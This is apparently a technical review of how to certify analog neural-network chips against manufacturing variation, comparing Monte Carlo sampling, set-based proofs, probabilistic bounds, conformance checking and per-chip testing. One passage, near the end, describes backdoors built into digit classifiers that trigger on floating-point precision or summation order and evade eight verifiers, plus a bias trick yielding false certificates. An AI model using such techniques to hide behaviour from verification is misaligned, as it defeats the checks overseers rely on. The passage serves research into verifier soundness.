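The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors within the limits, which also makes it pessimistic. If the errors are normally distributed and the limit is three sigma, only 1% of chips have a total error above 7.8.

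A zonotope program could use the ball with a small change in its last step. For an output of 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.05e₂, the box allows a deviation of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, while a ball of radius 1 allows √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11. The program still has to add the error terms from ReLU relaxation in full, because they are not independent random errors that tend to cancel. The ball therefore helps less in a deep network with many uncertain ReLUs.

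A third set, based on the central limit theorem, bounds only the plain sum of the errors. One error can grow without limit as long as another falls by the same amount, so this set needs a box as well. It also has to be adapted to each requirement, because a bound on e₁ + e₂ doesn't restrict an output that depends on e₁ − e₂.

Such a set does not have to contain most chips, as Graeb's ball showed. Gorissen and colleagues warn against choosing the set to contain most chips, because that makes it much larger than the desired guarantee requires.

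### Training for verifiability

Both papers on analog networks use ordinary TensorFlow training, which does not favour networks that are easy to verify. Certified training favours them by including the verifier's bound in the training loss. For each training image, the program computes a lower bound on how far the correct output exceeds each incorrect one, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes for interval bounds. It then adjusts the weights to raise these bounds.

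Certified training can greatly increase verified accuracy. On the same MNIST test for which *CTBENCH* reports a verified accuracy of almost 0%, a network with certified training reached 98.52%. Its accuracy under attack was 98.58%, so almost none of the images were left undecided. Another certified method reached 99.18% accuracy on unperturbed images in this test, slightly below the 99.50% for ordinary training. Krukowski and colleagues note that satisfactory accuracy becomes harder to reach as the perturbation used in training grows.

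These results are for changes to the input images, but process variation changes the weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), the preprint of the paper by Tsai and colleagues, builds their bound on the margin into a training loss. In deep networks that bound is much looser than a zonotope bound, but a designer could replace it in the loss with an enclosure of the fitted analog model.

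Training with random weight noise is more common for analog hardware but has a different purpose. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares adding random changes to the weights during training with training against the most harmful small change, using CrossSim simulations of an image classifier with 100 classes. Both methods improved accuracy over ordinary training. Random changes worked better for a memory technology with large errors, and harmful changes worked better for one with small errors. Such training may widen the leads and so make some inputs easier to verify, but the example from *CTBENCH* shows that a network can resist nearly every attack and still be almost impossible to verify.

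## Can the two methods be combined to bound the probability of failure?

A proof must cover the whole variation set, so if the verifier fails at one corner, the designer gets no guarantee, even though the rest of the set may contain nearly all chips. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem but needs millions of samples to bound very rare failures. Several methods combine proofs with probabilities or samples to get a useful lower bound on yield. Most come from research on ordinary networks or small analog circuits.

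### Adding up verified boxes

A designer can divide the variation set into boxes, verify each one separately and add up the probabilities of those that pass. Take a circuit with two independent normal parameters z₁ and z₂, measured in sigmas, that works as long as z₁ + z₂ is at most 4. A proof for the full three-sigma box fails because the sum reaches 6 in its worst corner. Three smaller boxes avoid that corner:

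| Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Highest sum | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 2 | −4 to 2 | 4 | 95.5% |
| 2 to 3 | −4 to 1 | 4 | 1.8% |
| −4 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 | 1.8% |

The boxes don't overlap, so the yield is at least 99.1%. The true yield is 99.8%, and more boxes along the boundary would bring the bound closer to it.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) apply this idea in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* to networks whose weights each have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Sampling every weight gives one ordinary network, much as manufacturing gives one chip, so the probability that a sampled network is safe corresponds to yield.

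Their program draws a set of weights and builds a box around it. It then uses interval or linear bounds to check whether every network in the box gives an acceptable output for every input in a chosen region. It repeats this up to thousands of times, merges overlapping boxes that pass, and adds up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a network's outputs are acceptable throughout the region. This holds however the program chose the boxes, because a poor choice only makes the bound lower.

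However, merging overlapping boxes into a larger one can include points where the circuit fails. For example, the smallest box around the first two boxes in the table contains such a point, at z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2. A sound program has to cut overlapping boxes into separate pieces instead.

For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons, the team used interval bounds to prove that at least 97% of random networks satisfy each of two requirements on when to advise a descent or a climb. Each proof took about two minutes. Linear bounds raised the guarantees to 98.0% and 98.7% but took five times as long. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the guarantee exceeded 90% on more than half of 100 images.

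That classifier has about 270,000 weights. If they vary independently, a single box that holds 90% of the random networks must extend 5.1 standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight. The approach therefore works only if the weights vary much less than the classifier can tolerate, which is unlikely for analog hardware with errors of several per cent.

Using many small boxes doesn't solve this problem. With 100 independent parameters, a box that extends one sigma either side of its centre holds at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of all chips, so even a million such boxes hold practically none.

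Shared variation is a much better fit because the 2026 model of the analog neuron has only two dominant parameters. Dividing each of their ranges into ten parts gives 100 boxes, and each proof can still cover the full range of the other parameters. At the published 1.77 seconds per proof, checking one digit takes about three minutes and checking 100 takes about five hours.

The designer then counts how many of the 100 digits the method verifies in each box. Adding up the probabilities of all boxes with a count of 80 or more gives a lower bound on the share of chips that reach 80% accuracy on these images. The verified accuracies published in 2026 come from one large box per sigma level, so they do not account for parts of the box where more digits could be verified.

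A program can also keep splitting the boxes it cannot decide, which is called branch and bound. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies this strategy to ordinary networks with random inputs.

### Sampling what the proof leaves undecided

The three boxes in the example leave 0.9% of chips undecided. The designer can draw Monte Carlo samples only from this undecided region. About 26% of the chips there fail, so 1,000 samples estimate the overall failure rate of 0.23% with a relative standard error of about 5%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 150,000 samples for the same precision. The samples also raise the lower bound on yield from 99.1% to 99.7%, but the new bound holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

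Combining the two methods can bound the failure rate with fewer samples than Monte Carlo alone. If proofs cover 99% of chips, 300 samples from the rest with no failures bound the failure rate there at 1%, and therefore the overall failure rate at 0.01%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 30,000 samples with no failures for the same bound. If proofs cover only half of all chips, the combined method needs 15,000.

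The samples can come from transistor-level simulation, but the proofs still depend on the fitted model's conformance.

### Carrying probability through the network

For many independent errors, it is better to calculate how the errors combine than to divide their ranges into boxes. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from an ordinary verifier that computes a linear lower bound on the correct output's lead over a rival:

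lead ≥ μ + A₁e₁ + … + A_N·e_N, with every e in [−1, 1]

A worst-case proof requires μ to be larger than |A₁| + … + |A_N|. If the errors are independent and symmetric, Hoeffding's inequality, which has the same form as the earlier bound for ellipsoids, also gives

probability of failure ≤ exp(−μ² / (2·(A₁² + … + A_N²)))

Suppose 100 errors can each change the lead by up to 0.01, and μ is 0.5. In the worst case the lead falls by 1, so the proof fails. But the formula bounds the probability of failure at e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million, without any sampling. With nine rivals, the designer adds up nine such bounds.

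The team tested this on random noise in the input pixels. Accepting a failure probability of 0.01% raised the amount of noise the method could certify by 76% for a two-layer digit network, 47% for three layers and 34% for four. For a seven-layer classifier of colour images, the gain was only 11%. If the digit network were linear and all 784 pixels mattered equally, it could tolerate 6.5 times as much noise. The real gains are probably much smaller because the linear bound has to hold throughout the box, so accepting some risk of failure doesn't reduce the errors from relaxing the ReLUs.

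Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, and the linear bound may not hold outside the box. *PROVEN* sets the box at three sigma and treats it as containing all the noise. With independent noise on 784 pixels, only 12% of noisy images have every pixel within three sigma. A strict guarantee has to add the probability that the noise falls outside the box. At six sigma that probability is about 1.5 in a million, but the larger box makes the linear bound looser.

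Probabilistic star sets avoid the relaxation by splitting at each ReLU. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines them as star sets whose noise symbols follow a multivariate normal distribution. For the earlier neuron with the value 0.2 + 0.4e, the ReLU returns zero when e is below −0.5. If the limits of ±1 for e are three sigma, this threshold is 1.5 sigma below nominal, so this piece of the set holds about 6.7% of chips. After the last layer, the program adds up the probabilities of the pieces that violate the specification.

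*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the collision-avoidance networks from the verification competition. The 90 checks took about 24 hours on 16 processor cores, with single checks taking from five seconds to two hours. In one case the exact calculation produced 376,352 pieces, 80,621 of them unsafe, and took 21 minutes. Discarding pieces with a probability below 10⁻⁵ cut the time to under four minutes, but the method could then only place the failure probability between 0.0004% and 5.4%.

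The exact result for this case is a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, so about 90 of the 10 million Monte Carlo samples in the same comparison should have failed, but only 4 did. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Both methods have been tested on random inputs but not on random weights. *PROVEN*'s inequality could apply to device mismatch if a verifier supplied a bound that is linear in the mismatch symbols. Probabilistic stars are harder to adapt because mismatch in several layers multiplies unknowns together, and a star set can represent only sums of unknowns.

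### Testing a fitted model on fresh samples

Engineers combined simulation and proof for analog circuits well before the work on neural networks. Miller and Brewer (2013), in *Formal Verification of Analog Circuit Parameters Across Variation Utilizing SAT*, ran 30,000 Monte Carlo simulations of transistors and used the range of the central 99.9% of results to limit the current at each voltage. They then encoded these limits and Kirchhoff's laws as true-or-false conditions. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether such conditions can all hold at once, ruled out voltages the circuit could never reach.

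For an amplifier with 14 transistors, the solver took between 2 seconds and 7 minutes to find eight voltage limits, depending on how finely the model divided the transistor curves. The method handles only steady voltages and currents. It also lets every transistor take its worst value independently, so it is pessimistic in the same way as a box of mismatch errors.

*From Statistical Model Checking to Statistical Model Inference* (Zhang, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2013) instead attaches a statistical guarantee to the fitted model. The method fits a polynomial to a property of the circuit, such as an oscillator's frequency, and then looks for an interval that covers the polynomial's error, starting from zero width. The program repeatedly simulates a fresh random chip and checks whether the result lies within the interval around the prediction. If it doesn't, the program widens the interval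 to include it. The program stops once K results in a row lie within the interval.

If every coverage between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the number of successes needed for odds of T to 1 that the interval covers at least a share θ of chips is

K ≥ ln(T + 1) / (−ln θ) − 1

At odds of 100 to 1, K is 89 for 95% coverage and 459 for 99% coverage. Like the 3/n rule, the formula does not contain the number of parameters, although fitting a polynomial in more parameters takes more simulations.

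Restarting the count weakens the guarantee somewhat. An interval that covers less than 95% of chips has at most about a 1% chance of passing 89 samples in a row, but every failed run adds another chance of accepting an interval that is too narrow. The designer can correct for this by keeping the final interval unchanged and testing it once more on fresh samples.

The team tested the method on a ring oscillator with six varying transistor widths and an operational amplifier with up to eight varying parameters. The oscillator needed 415 simulations. Each of the amplifier's nine specifications needed between 223 and 441, compared with 1,000 in the Monte Carlo runs. The two methods agreed on which specifications the amplifier met.

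For the two specifications that the network did not always meet, the fitted models put at least 57% and 89% of chips in the safe region, while Monte Carlo estimated yields of 65% and 96%. Up to 5% of chips may lie outside the interval, and subtracting them gives strict lower bounds on yield of 52% and 84%. Unlike a simple pass rate, the fitted models also show which parameter values are safe.

The scenario approach, a theory from robust optimisation, gives a guarantee for several limits fitted to the same samples. If the designer fits d numbers to find the smallest limits that contain all n samples, the bound is the same as for a Monte Carlo run of n samples with d − 1 failures. The range from the lowest to the highest output has two fitted numbers, so with 95% confidence, at most 4.7/n of chips lie outside it, or 0.47% for 1,000 samples.

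The same rule could determine a separate remainder for each of the 64 weight codes in the 2026 neuron model. A designer could simulate all 64 weights on 10,000 virtual chips and use each code's largest deviation from its polynomial as its remainder. If the polynomials come from other samples, then with 95% confidence at most 0.78% of chips exceed at least one of the 64 remainders.

Conformal inference applies a similar argument to the outputs of a whole network. In the version that Tumlin and colleagues include in NNV, the program trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the model's error on separate calibration samples, and enlarges the model's output set based on that error. With 9,230 calibration samples, there is 99.9% confidence that the enlarged set contains at least 99.9% of the network's outputs. The scenario formula also gives 9,230 samples when two numbers are fitted.

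Tumlin and colleagues tested this on three properties of an object detector and verified each in about two minutes. Their samples were random images given to a fixed network. To account for process variation, each sample would have to be a new virtual chip, and 9,230 Spectre simulations of the small digit network would take more than three days for one image. Counting failures takes fewer simulations, because 6,905 without a failure show with the same confidence that at most 0.1% of chips fail. But with an output set, the designer can check a different specification without running new simulations.

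*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* automates the simpler approach of counting failures. Its tool, PROVERO, checks with a chosen confidence whether a property's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. It only needs to run the network, and it also works for networks that behave randomly.

### Letting a solver choose which chips to simulate

*HFMV* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) combines simulation with a solver to find rare failures. The program first simulates 200 random chips and trains a statistical model that predicts a circuit's performance and how uncertain that prediction is. It then adds 400 simulations where the predictions are most uncertain. A solver searches the whole variation set for chips that the model predicts will almost certainly fail. If there are none, the program gradually lowers the required probability of failure until the solver finds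 candidates. It simulates about 350 of these, retrains the model and repeats the search.

The team tested an amplifier with 15 variation parameters, a power converter with 44 and a voltage regulator with 60. For each of ten specifications, the new method found a failure within four sigma after 600 to 1,507 simulations. Monte Carlo runs of 45,000 to 649,000 samples found none, and neither did scaled-sigma sampling with 4,000 to 6,000 samples. For one specification of the power converter, the new method took about 14 hours in all, while the Monte Carlo runs for that circuit took 29 days.

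Like the worst-case searches on compute-in-memory hardware, this method finds failures without estimating how often they occur. The comparison with Monte Carlo doesn't provide that estimate either, because the samples were spread evenly over the box, so each parameter typically deviated by 2.3 sigma instead of 1 sigma.

The method can also pass a circuit when the solver finds no likely failure and the model's uncertainty is low. This verdict depends on the trained model being right about chips that nobody has simulated. All 18 published tests ended with failures, so they provide no evidence of how reliable a pass is.

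### A sequence for an analog network

None of these experiments used neural network hardware.

| Method | What varied in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verified boxes (Wicker and colleagues) | Weights of Bayesian networks | Certain lower bound on the share of safe networks |
| *PROVEN* | Inputs of ordinary networks | Certain bound on failure probability if errors are bounded and independent |
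| Probabilistic stars (Tran and colleagues) | Inputs of ordinary networks | Failure probability, exact or between two limits |
| Model inference (Zhang and colleagues) | Transistors in an oscillator and an amplifier | Safe region with statistical confidence |
| Conformal inference (Tumlin and colleagues) | Inputs of an object detector | Output set with statistical confidence |
| Solver-guided simulation (Hu and colleagues) | Transistors in three analog circuits | Examples of failing chips |

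NNV comes closest to combining the two methods for hardware because it can verify ranges of weights and also includes conformal inference, but Tumlin and colleagues tested these features separately.

For an analog network with both shared variation and mismatch, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Search the fitted model for failing chips and confirm them at transistor level. If a failure lies close to nominal, the design needs to change before anyone spends time on a proof.
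2. Measure on fresh virtual chips how often the fitted model fails to contain the circuit's behaviour. Call the upper limit on this share ε.
3. Divide the few shared parameters into boxes and calculate the probability of each box.
4. In each box, use a bound like *PROVEN*'s to limit the probability δ that mismatch causes a failure. The bound has to hold for every value of the shared parameters in the box.
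5. Sample the boxes that remain undecided, or count all their chips as failures.

If the undecided boxes count as failures, the yield is at least

Σ P(box) · (1 − δ) − ε

where the sum runs over the decided boxes. Take the three boxes from the two-parameter example. If mismatch causes failures in at most 0.1% of chips in the large box and 2% in the two small ones, the sum is 98.9%. Subtracting an ε of 0.8% leaves a yield of at least 98.1%, with the statistical confidence of the test in step 2.

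Steps 2 and 4 require a fitted model that includes both shared variation and mismatch, which Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues have left to future work. Until such a model exists, the designer can verify shared variation with sets and estimate the effect of mismatch by sampling.

A final Monte Carlo run of the complete circuit, with new seeds, can reveal mistakes anywhere in the calculation. If the guaranteed yield is 98.1%, about 19 failures in 1,000 samples would be consistent with it. Forty failures would mean that the fitted model, the software or one of the assumptions about the errors is wrong.

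## What can each method certify for safety-critical hardware?

A final Monte Carlo run can reveal errors in the fitted model but not in the foundry's statistical model, because every sample comes from the foundry's model. If the foundry measured its distributions on last year's wafers and the process has drifted since, new simulations will match the old ones but not the chips the factory now makes. The formal method has the same error, because its fitted model and the limits of its variation set come from the same simulations.

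The only remedy is to compare simulated devices with manufactured ones, as the BrainScaleS team did for 128 synapse drivers. A sample of that size can show that the simulated average or spread is wrong, but it provides little information about the tail of the distribution. A fault that affects one device in a hundred has a 28% chance of not appearing in the sample.

### Conformance

A safety result for a model also holds for the real system if the system conforms to the model. Strictly, this means the model must contain every output the real system could produce, including those nobody has recorded.

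*Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) distinguishes proving reachset conformance from checking it. If the system is itself a more detailed model, one can prove conformance by computing both output sets and showing that the simpler model's set encloses the other. Nobody can compute the set of all outputs of a real circuit, so one can only check that the model's set contains the measurements taken so far. A single measurement outside the set refutes conformance, but this check can never prove it.

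In *Establishing Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Analog Circuits*, Kochdumper, Tarraf and colleagues (2020) build a conformant model in two steps. They first compare a simple approximate model with detailed simulations. Whenever a simulated voltage lies outside the set the model predicts, the algorithm calculates a disturbance that would explain the difference and widens the range of allowed disturbances to include it. They then repeat the process with measurements of the real circuit, widening a separate range that accounts for sensor noise and manufacturing inaccuracies. For example, if the simple model predicts 1.00 V and two simulations give 0.99 and 1.02 V, the first range becomes −0.01 to 0.02 V. A measurement of 1.05 V is 0.03 V above the highest voltage this range allows, so the second range is extended to 0.03 V.

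The test circuit was a low-pass filter, and the team used six input signals to fit the ranges. The finished model also contained the measurements for two signals not used in the fit. The team then used this model to prove that the output stays above −1.5 V for 0.2 seconds for every input signal between 0 and 3 V, and concluded that the real filter meets this specification. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the proof covers infinitely many signals and the hardware was measured for only eight. The measurements also appear to come from a single filter, so the second range describes how that filter differs from its simulation, and the model might not fit another filter with slightly different resistors.

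Researchers verifying analog networks have so far taken only the first of these steps, since they compare the fitted model with simulations and not with manufactured chips. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) call a model conformant if its ranges contain all measurements. Their three-sigma model is not conformant, because some simulated outputs fell outside its enclosures.

Counting the outputs inside an enclosure can also hide an error in the model. Althoff explains that a measurement outside a set larger than the model's true output range refutes conformance, but confirming conformance takes a set smaller than that range. Suppose the fitted model can produce currents from 40 to 60 nA, the computed enclosure runs from 30 to 70 nA, and a simulated chip gives 65 nA. The chip counts as enclosed although the model can't produce its output. The proof for that network is still valid, because it holds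 for everything in the enclosure. But if a designer uses the same neuron model for another network, the enclosure may be tighter and may no longer cover the error.

An error in the other direction is also possible. CORA, the toolbox behind the analog verifiers, had only approximate tests for whether a point lies in a polynomial zonotope, and these can fail to confirm that a point is inside. If the 2026 team used such a test, some of the reported outliers may actually lie inside the zonotope.

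Althoff's distinction suggests a way to strengthen the weakest step. Because the transistor-level description of a neuron is a model, one could in principle prove that the fitted formula encloses it for every parameter value in the variation set. A proof for a single neuron would apply to every network built from it. The computation would be difficult because the neuron has more than 50 transistor parameters, and Althoff remarks that engineers often resort to simulation even when both systems are models. The step from the transistor model to the manufactured chip would still be unproven.

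### What the published certificates leave out

No published proof covers shared variation and device mismatch together, and separate proofs for each do not guarantee the correct answer when both occur. For example, if the correct output leads by 0.10 and each source of error alone can reduce that lead by up to 0.06, both proofs succeed, but a chip with both errors can lose 0.12 and give the wrong answer.

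Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) also leave noise to future work. A verifier could give each source of noise its own symbol, but three sigma would be a poor limit for that symbol because noise changes with every use. A normally distributed noise current falls more than three sigma from its mean in about one of 370 draws, so a chip that classifies 100 inputs per second would leave the verified set about every four seconds.

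Temperature changes the size of the mismatch errors. The thermal voltage in the subthreshold equation is proportional to absolute temperature, so it falls from 26 mV at room temperature to 20 mV at −40 °C and rises to 34 mV at 125 °C. With a slope factor of 1.3, a threshold voltage 5 mV too low raises the current by 16% at room temperature, 21% at −40 °C and 12% at 125 °C. An error limit fitted at room temperature would therefore be too small for hardware in a car in winter.

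Ageing changes a chip's parameters after factory testing, so a chip that started near the edge of the variation set may drift outside it. Manufacturing defects are a separate problem because they are not small deviations. A missing contact, for example, can remove a weight entirely, which no three-sigma range around the designed value covers. The Bremen study allowed for dead memory cells, but the resulting bounds were too wide for safety-critical use.

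Monte Carlo simulation can include more of these effects. It can sample mismatch and shared variation together, simulate each sampled chip at several temperatures, and add noise, or an ageing model if the foundry supplies one. It usually leaves out defects too, because the foundry's statistical model describes the spread among working devices.

Finally, each published proof covers one test input. The method can start from a set of inputs, so it could also cover small changes to an image, but this would enlarge every set it computes afterward. Even then, a proof for one person's handwritten 4 would not apply to a 4 written by someone else.

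### Verifiers and deployed arithmetic

Digital networks have a smaller version of the same gap between model and hardware. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but processors use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the verified object and the running program. The paper sets analog computing aside as experimental.

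*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a network's accuracy can depend heavily on the arithmetic of the computer running it. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when the computer adds from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. The team connected neurons that compute such sums to a backdoor in a digit classifier, which then had 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Other versions were sensitive to the order of additions. The accuracy of one rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the number of images processed together increased from 1 to 10.

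The team then tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to order. Szász and colleagues conclude that a sound verifier for deployed networks has to follow the exact precision, rounding and order of operations on the target machine, which is feasible only if the machine always computes in the same order. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error has a known limit.

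These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary ones seem much less vulnerable. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates in three normally trained image classifiers. He found some for image changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size, but none at the standard sizes of 0.14 to 0.3 that the certificates are meant for. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors from the large numbers remain after the subtraction. He found false certificates for 24 of the 9,549 certified test images in the modified network. Murray's certifier, which adds a bound on the rounding error, rejects all the certificates that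 he had shown to be false.

Checking the program code directly is not yet a practical alternative. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%. The theoretical outlook is better, because verifying a network with finite-width arithmetic against linear specifications is in the same complexity class as verifying it with exact numbers, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026).

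For an analog network, rounding in the verifier is a minor concern, since it could only matter where an enclosure narrowly misses the decision boundary. The gap between model and hardware is far larger than for a digital network. A 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, while a mirrored current may easily be off by 5%, nearly a million times as much.

Murray's trick also has an analog counterpart in the 2025 mismatch formula, which understates the possible error when positive and negative currents nearly cancel. If currents of 200 and −195 nA can each be off by 1%, their sum can be off by 3.95 nA, but the formula allows only 0.05 nA, which is 1% of the 5 nA sum. A network with many near-cancellations could pass verification and fail on most chips. Training could produce some of them by accident, so a designer should check for them before relying on the formula.

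### What aviation guidance asks for

Safety regulators have begun to state what evidence they expect for neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works in a team with human crews. The paper is not yet definitive guidance, but EASA plans to turn it into rules and accepted means of compliance through a separate rulemaking task.

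The concept paper asks for statistical evidence. Applicants should provide a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate seen in development and the one in operation. Such a bound has the form

probability (gap < ε) > 1 − δ

One classical bound depends on the complexity d of the network, called its VC dimension, and on the number N of training examples:

gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

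The small analog digit network has 2,060 weights, and using that number for d probably sets it too low. Even so, with 60,000 training images and δ = 5%, the formula allows a gap of 37 percentage points, which is useless for a safety case. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points to an alternative that uses a separate test set and does not depend on the network's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this type, gives a gap of 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 test images.

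EASA also calls formal methods promising for assessing robustness under adverse conditions, but says that they currently appear limited to local evaluations, which cover the neighborhood of individual inputs. Applicants must also show that converting the trained model to run on the target hardware preserves its required properties within stated tolerances, and EASA expects this to need specific verification methods, such as formal ones. Set-based verification of an analog network fits this objective well, with correct classification as the property and the variation set as the tolerance. Even with such a proof, applicants have to run the converted model on the test set.

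*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to gather evidence on the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The study lists scalability as an open problem.

It is less clear how the objectives apply to a batch of analog chips. The objectives refer to one trained model and one converted model, but every analog chip contains a slightly different converted model. An applicant would have to agree with EASA whether to evaluate a sample of chips, every chip, or a proven set of chips. Existing hardware guidance covers application-specific chips in general, but EASA says graphics processors and other AI accelerators need their own guidance.

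Verifying a network over a set of chips can give a statistical lower bound on accuracy that holds for every chip in the set. The 2026 method verified 71 of 100 digits for every chip within two sigma. If those digits are a random sample of the images the chips will see in use, then with 95% confidence at least 63% of all such images can be verified in the same way. Every chip in the set would then classify at least 63% of new images correctly, provided the fitted model conforms to the circuit. Testing one chip, or averaging over simulated chips, cannot give a guarantee for every chip in the set. A bound of 63% is too low for any safety function, but the same argument would give a higher bound for a better circuit.

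### Failure rates and fixed variation

Hardware safety targets often concern random failures, which occur at unpredictable times in a working chip. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) gives the example of radiation that flips a stored bit and silently degrades a formally verified network. Engineers express such failures as a rate per hour of operation, and ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, states its targets for them in this form.

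Manufacturing variation produces a share of bad chips, whereas random failures occur at a rate per hour of operation. In a batch of a million chips that each run for 10,000 hours, a random failure rate of one in a billion per hour leads to about ten failures. If manufacturing variation makes one in a billion chips bad, the same batch most likely contains no bad chips.

A Monte Carlo yield estimate alone can't show that a design meets an hourly failure target, because the failure rate also depends on how often a bad chip misclassifies its inputs. Suppose one chip in a million misclassifies one input in 10,000 because of mismatch, and each chip classifies ten inputs per second. That chip fails 3.6 times per hour. The average over all chips is only 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, but all of the failures occur in the one bad chip.

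Redundancy also works differently for bit flips and analog variation. Kushner and colleagues propose storing three copies of the most important bits, so that if one copy flips, the other two outvote it. Three analog chips from the same wafer have independent mismatch but similar shared variation. If the shared variation causes an error, all three chips may give the same wrong answer, which voting can't correct.

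### Which claims the two methods support

Every result in the table depends on the foundry's model being right. The formal results also depend on the fitted model conforming to the circuit.

| Claim | Monte Carlo simulation | Set-based verification |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over chips | Yes, often with a few dozen samples | Lower bound only |
| Yield above 99% | Yes, with 299 samples and no failures (95% confidence) | Yes, if the verified sets hold more than 99% of chips |
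| Failure below one in a billion | Only with 3 billion samples, or with assumptions about the failure region | Only if the set holds all but a billionth of chips and conformance is equally certain |
| No failure within a variation set | No, but it can find a failure | Yes, for the inputs checked |
| Correctness of one particular chip | Only if its parameters are known well enough to simulate it | Yes, for the inputs checked, if its parameters lie in the set |
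| Correctness on unseen inputs | Statistical, if test inputs represent those in use | Certain only within a verified region of inputs, otherwise statistical |

Multiplying the share of digits verified by the share of chips in the set gives a lower bound on average accuracy. For the fully connected digit network at two sigma, these shares are 71% and 91%, so the average over all chips is at least 65% on these digits, even if the remaining chips misclassify every digit. Monte Carlo gives a much more useful figure for average accuracy.

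For the one-in-a-billion row, a formal proof needs no samples, but checking by sampling that chips conform to the fitted model takes as many simulations as plain Monte Carlo. With two independent normal parameters, the proof's variation set would have to extend to about 6.2 sigma. If a designer checks the model on 1,000 fresh virtual chips and finds no outlier, up to 0.3% of chips may still behave in ways that the model doesn't contain, and any of them may fail. Lowering this share to one in a billion by sampling takes 3 billion simulations. Simulating one neuron takes less computation than simulating a whole network, but the check then has to show that the neurons also behave as modelled when connected.

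A proof of conformance at transistor level would remove this limit, but the claim would still depend on the foundry's distribution being accurate at six sigma, where the foundry has hardly any measurements. Neither method can currently certify such a failure rate for a real analog network.

The claim in the fourth row needs no probability distribution. It is appropriate when a contract or factory test guarantees that every delivered chip lies within stated limits.

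### Testing and calibrating each chip

A factory can test each chip before delivery, so it does not need to predict how that chip turned out. The test includes every effect present at the time, modelled or not, so it covers mismatch, shared variation and most defects. It is also fast, because the network runs on the chip itself instead of in a simulation.

Suppose the test uses images that the nominal network classifies correctly, and a chip is bad if it misclassifies more than 1% of such images. A chip just above this limit has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen images without an error. If 10,000 chips in a batch of a million are bad, the expected number that pass is at most about 490. With 1,000 images, it falls below one. The calculation doesn't require a foundry model or a fitted model.

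Demanding a perfect score also rejects good chips. A chip that gets only 0.1% of images wrong fails a 1,000-image test 63% of the time, so a factory would normally allow a few errors and use more images. The result holds only for inputs like those in the test set, at the temperature and supply voltage of the test, and at the time of the test. A car maker would have to test at several temperatures, and a product with drifting memory cells would need another test later in its life.

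If a chip can be calibrated, the designer no longer has to prove that one fixed design works for every p in the variation set, only that each p has a suitable setting and that the calibration procedure finds it. Monte Carlo simulation handles this by calibrating each virtual chip, as the BrainScaleS team does. A verifier could instead use the error that remains after calibration as its variation set. If a current can be off by 12% either way and the chip can correct it in steps of 4%, the largest remaining error is 2%. A proof for 2% is much easier to obtain than one for 12%, as long as calibration doesn't increase some other error.

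Measurements can also show that a particular chip lies in the variation set, as write-verify programming does for memory cells. If the designer adds the measurement error to the limits, a proof for the programming tolerance would apply to every chip that passes, whatever the distribution of the errors. No sound verifier can prove the usual tolerance safe for LeNet, because Yan and colleagues found a failure within it. A useful proof may exist at the tighter limit of 0.009, where the worst loss they found was small.

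Measuring the mismatch of every transistor in the 130 nm circuit is impractical, but a few test structures on the chip could measure the variation its transistors share. The factory could then look up a proof for a small box around the measured values instead of one for the full three-sigma range. A proof for a smaller box should cover more digits, though never more than that chip classifies correctly.

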